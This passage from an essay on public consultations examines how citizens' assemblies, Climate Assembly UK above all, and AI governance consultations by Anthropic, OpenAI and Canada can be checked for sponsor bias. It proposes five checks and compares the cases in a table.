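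Each side left out something important. Clark is right about the votes, and Extinction Rebellion should have reported them. But members had voted without new evidence, and on the first proposal the two sides were about one person apart. Extinction Rebellion had also objected to the fixed date before it lost the votes, in *Parliamentary Citizens’ Assembly on Climate Change* (2019), almost three months before the first meeting, and again two days before that meeting. *Initial thoughts about Climate Assembly UK* (2020) called the process robust despite the group's objections and told activists not to disrupt it.

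Some members of the movement took the result well. Steve Melia, an academic who belonged to Extinction Rebellion, spoke to the assembly about transport. Assembly members were reluctant to restrict driving, which disappointed people he knew in the movement. In *A wake up call*, published in The Ecologist, Melia called the assembly's reluctance "a sign that the process is working".

Reversing the numbers is a useful test of the movement's official response. If 36% had wanted an earlier date and 35% had not, again without hearing evidence, Extinction Rebellion probably would not have asked for a new assembly on the grounds that members were badly informed, but its opponents probably would have. Pile, writing for Net Zero Watch, a group that campaigns against net-zero policies, already questioned what standing the assembly's findings should have.

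The promise to abide by an assembly's decision therefore remains largely untested. A better test would be a new assembly that heard the case for reaching net zero by 2025, by 2050 or by a later date, and the case for having no target. DW's *Citizens' Assemblies* quotes the expert Escobar, who thinks the members should even include a proportionate number of climate deniers. Extinction Rebellion and Net Zero Watch could each say beforehand what they would do if the assembly decided against them.

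The same question can be asked about AI. Before an assembly met, a group that wants a pause could promise that if the verdict favoured building, it would publish that verdict and stop claiming public support for a pause unless new evidence appeared. A company could state what it would do if members told it not to train its next model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked a question in its exercise that could have produced such a result.

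An assembly may also be the wrong body. O'Malley, in *Extinction Rebellion’s climate change plan is bad*, argues that Britain's main parties have already accepted the principle of net zero. He thinks politicians who answer to voters should make the shifting trade-offs that remain over the coming decades, such as whether people should pay more for heating to cut emissions. He is more open to assemblies that settle a principle, as Ireland's did on abortion. By that reasoning, an assembly might suit the unsettled question of whether to build superintelligence, while a legislature would be better at adjusting the rules every year.

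### Five checks and their costs

An outsider can turn the third answer into five checks on a consultation. Each costs the sponsor something, and each has a limit.

Opponents should help write the questions. This is easy in a poll, because each side can word its own version. It takes longer in an assembly, where the two sides have to agree on a question or let members hear both versions. Opponents might stall or refuse to take part, as many Canadian groups did. They also need real power over the wording. Climate Assembly UK had advisers from across the political spectrum, but the committees had already fixed the 2050 date.

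The options should include both stopping AI development and doing nothing, which differ because companies keep building if a government does nothing. Including them means the sponsor might not get the outcome it wants. Organisers also have to provide evidence about each option, which takes up meeting time. Without that evidence, the extra options are little more than a formality, as the British members found when they voted on the date.

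Sponsors should commit in advance to a reasoned response. One model is a British climate bill that Extinction Rebellion supported. Any recommendation backed by 80% of an assembly would go into the government's strategy. Parliament would debate the rest and explain why it rejected any of them. Of the eleven proposals on transparency and accountability that Climate Assembly UK passed, nine would have gone into the strategy. A carbon tax, which had 53% support, would only have been debated.

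That threshold makes the promise easier for a government to keep, but it favors proposals that hardly anyone opposes. The most popular one, with 96% support, was that net zero should be a cross-party issue. A reasoned response can also be a polite refusal, so its main value is that the sponsor has to give reasons the public can judge. Among British members, 88% asked for a follow-up on which recommendations the government had taken into account, which it hadn't, and why.

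Raw data should be public. Organisers have to protect people's privacy, which can mean removing names and identifying details from thousands of answers, and the data can't reveal questions that nobody asked. But publishing the data lets readers check other people's claims about the result. Extinction Rebellion told the press that the 88% had wanted a follow-up on what the assembly hadn't covered, which isn't what they had asked for. Melia wrote that the largest group was unsure about an earlier date, which was true of only one of the two votes. Anyone can find both errors because the assembly published its figures. Ovadya and colleagues point out that a good process also has to withstand false claims of manipulation, and publication can protect an honest sponsor against them.

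Someone independent should write the summary of an assembly's recommendations. *The government's 2050 net-zero target will set us up for guaranteed failure*, a newspaper column by the campaigner McCarthy, described a second assembly on the net-zero date as the first one's "most important recommendation". The members had proposed another assembly that "could include" the date, and 59% of them supported it, the lowest share for any proposal in its category. Someone with no stake in the date would be less likely to make that mistake.

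Extinction Rebellion wants organisers chosen by open competition, with safeguards to stop the government, lobbyists and Extinction Rebellion itself from influencing the choice. Such independence costs money, usually as part of the cost of the whole process. Extinction Rebellion puts the cost of France's climate convention at €5.6 million, or about €37,000 for each of its 150 members, and the budget for Scotland's climate assembly at £1.4 million. A government or a large AI company could afford this, but most charities could not.

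Independent authors also make mistakes, and they may want the sponsor's next contract. Climate Assembly UK reports that its charitable funders had no say in how it ran or what it covered, and describes its recommendations as "internally consistent". But Melia found that one chapter would let air travel grow by 25% to 50% by 2050, which would require removing a lot of carbon from the atmosphere, while another chapter rejected the technology that might remove it. Members should see the draft summary and be able to attach a dissent.

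### How the cases compare

The table applies the checks to the main exercises and to one proposal.

| Case | Opponents helped write the questions | Stopping or doing nothing was an option | Response promised in advance | Raw data public | Independent summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | No, though participants wrote most statements | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | No | No | No, though it explained some decisions afterwards | Yes | No |
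| British copyright consultation | No | Yes, keeping the existing law | Not at first, but Parliament later required a report | Totals for each option | No |
| Canada's AI sprint | No | No | No | Yes | No, staff used language models |
| People's Consultation, Canada | No | Yes, people could question adoption itself | No, the government had promised nothing | Yes | No, organisers published the submissions instead |
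| French climate convention | No, the government fixed the target | No | Yes, but the government didn't fully keep its promise | The proposals | Members made the proposals themselves |
| Climate Assembly UK | Advisers from several sides, but Parliament fixed the date | Not in the main question | No | Vote shares and recorded presentations | Yes, mostly |
| Landemore and Tang's worldwide assembly | Left open | Yes, slowing down | Left open | Left open | Left open |

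None of the completed exercises passes every check. Sponsors have been most willing to publish data, which doesn't oblige them to change anything. They have been much less willing to let opponents write the questions or to promise a response, either of which would reduce their control over the result.

The number of checks an exercise passes doesn't reliably show whether the sponsor got its way. The British copyright consultation passes few of them, yet the government didn't get its way. France made the boldest promise and didn't fully keep it. The checks make a hidden agenda easier to detect, but someone outside the process still needs enough power to act on it.
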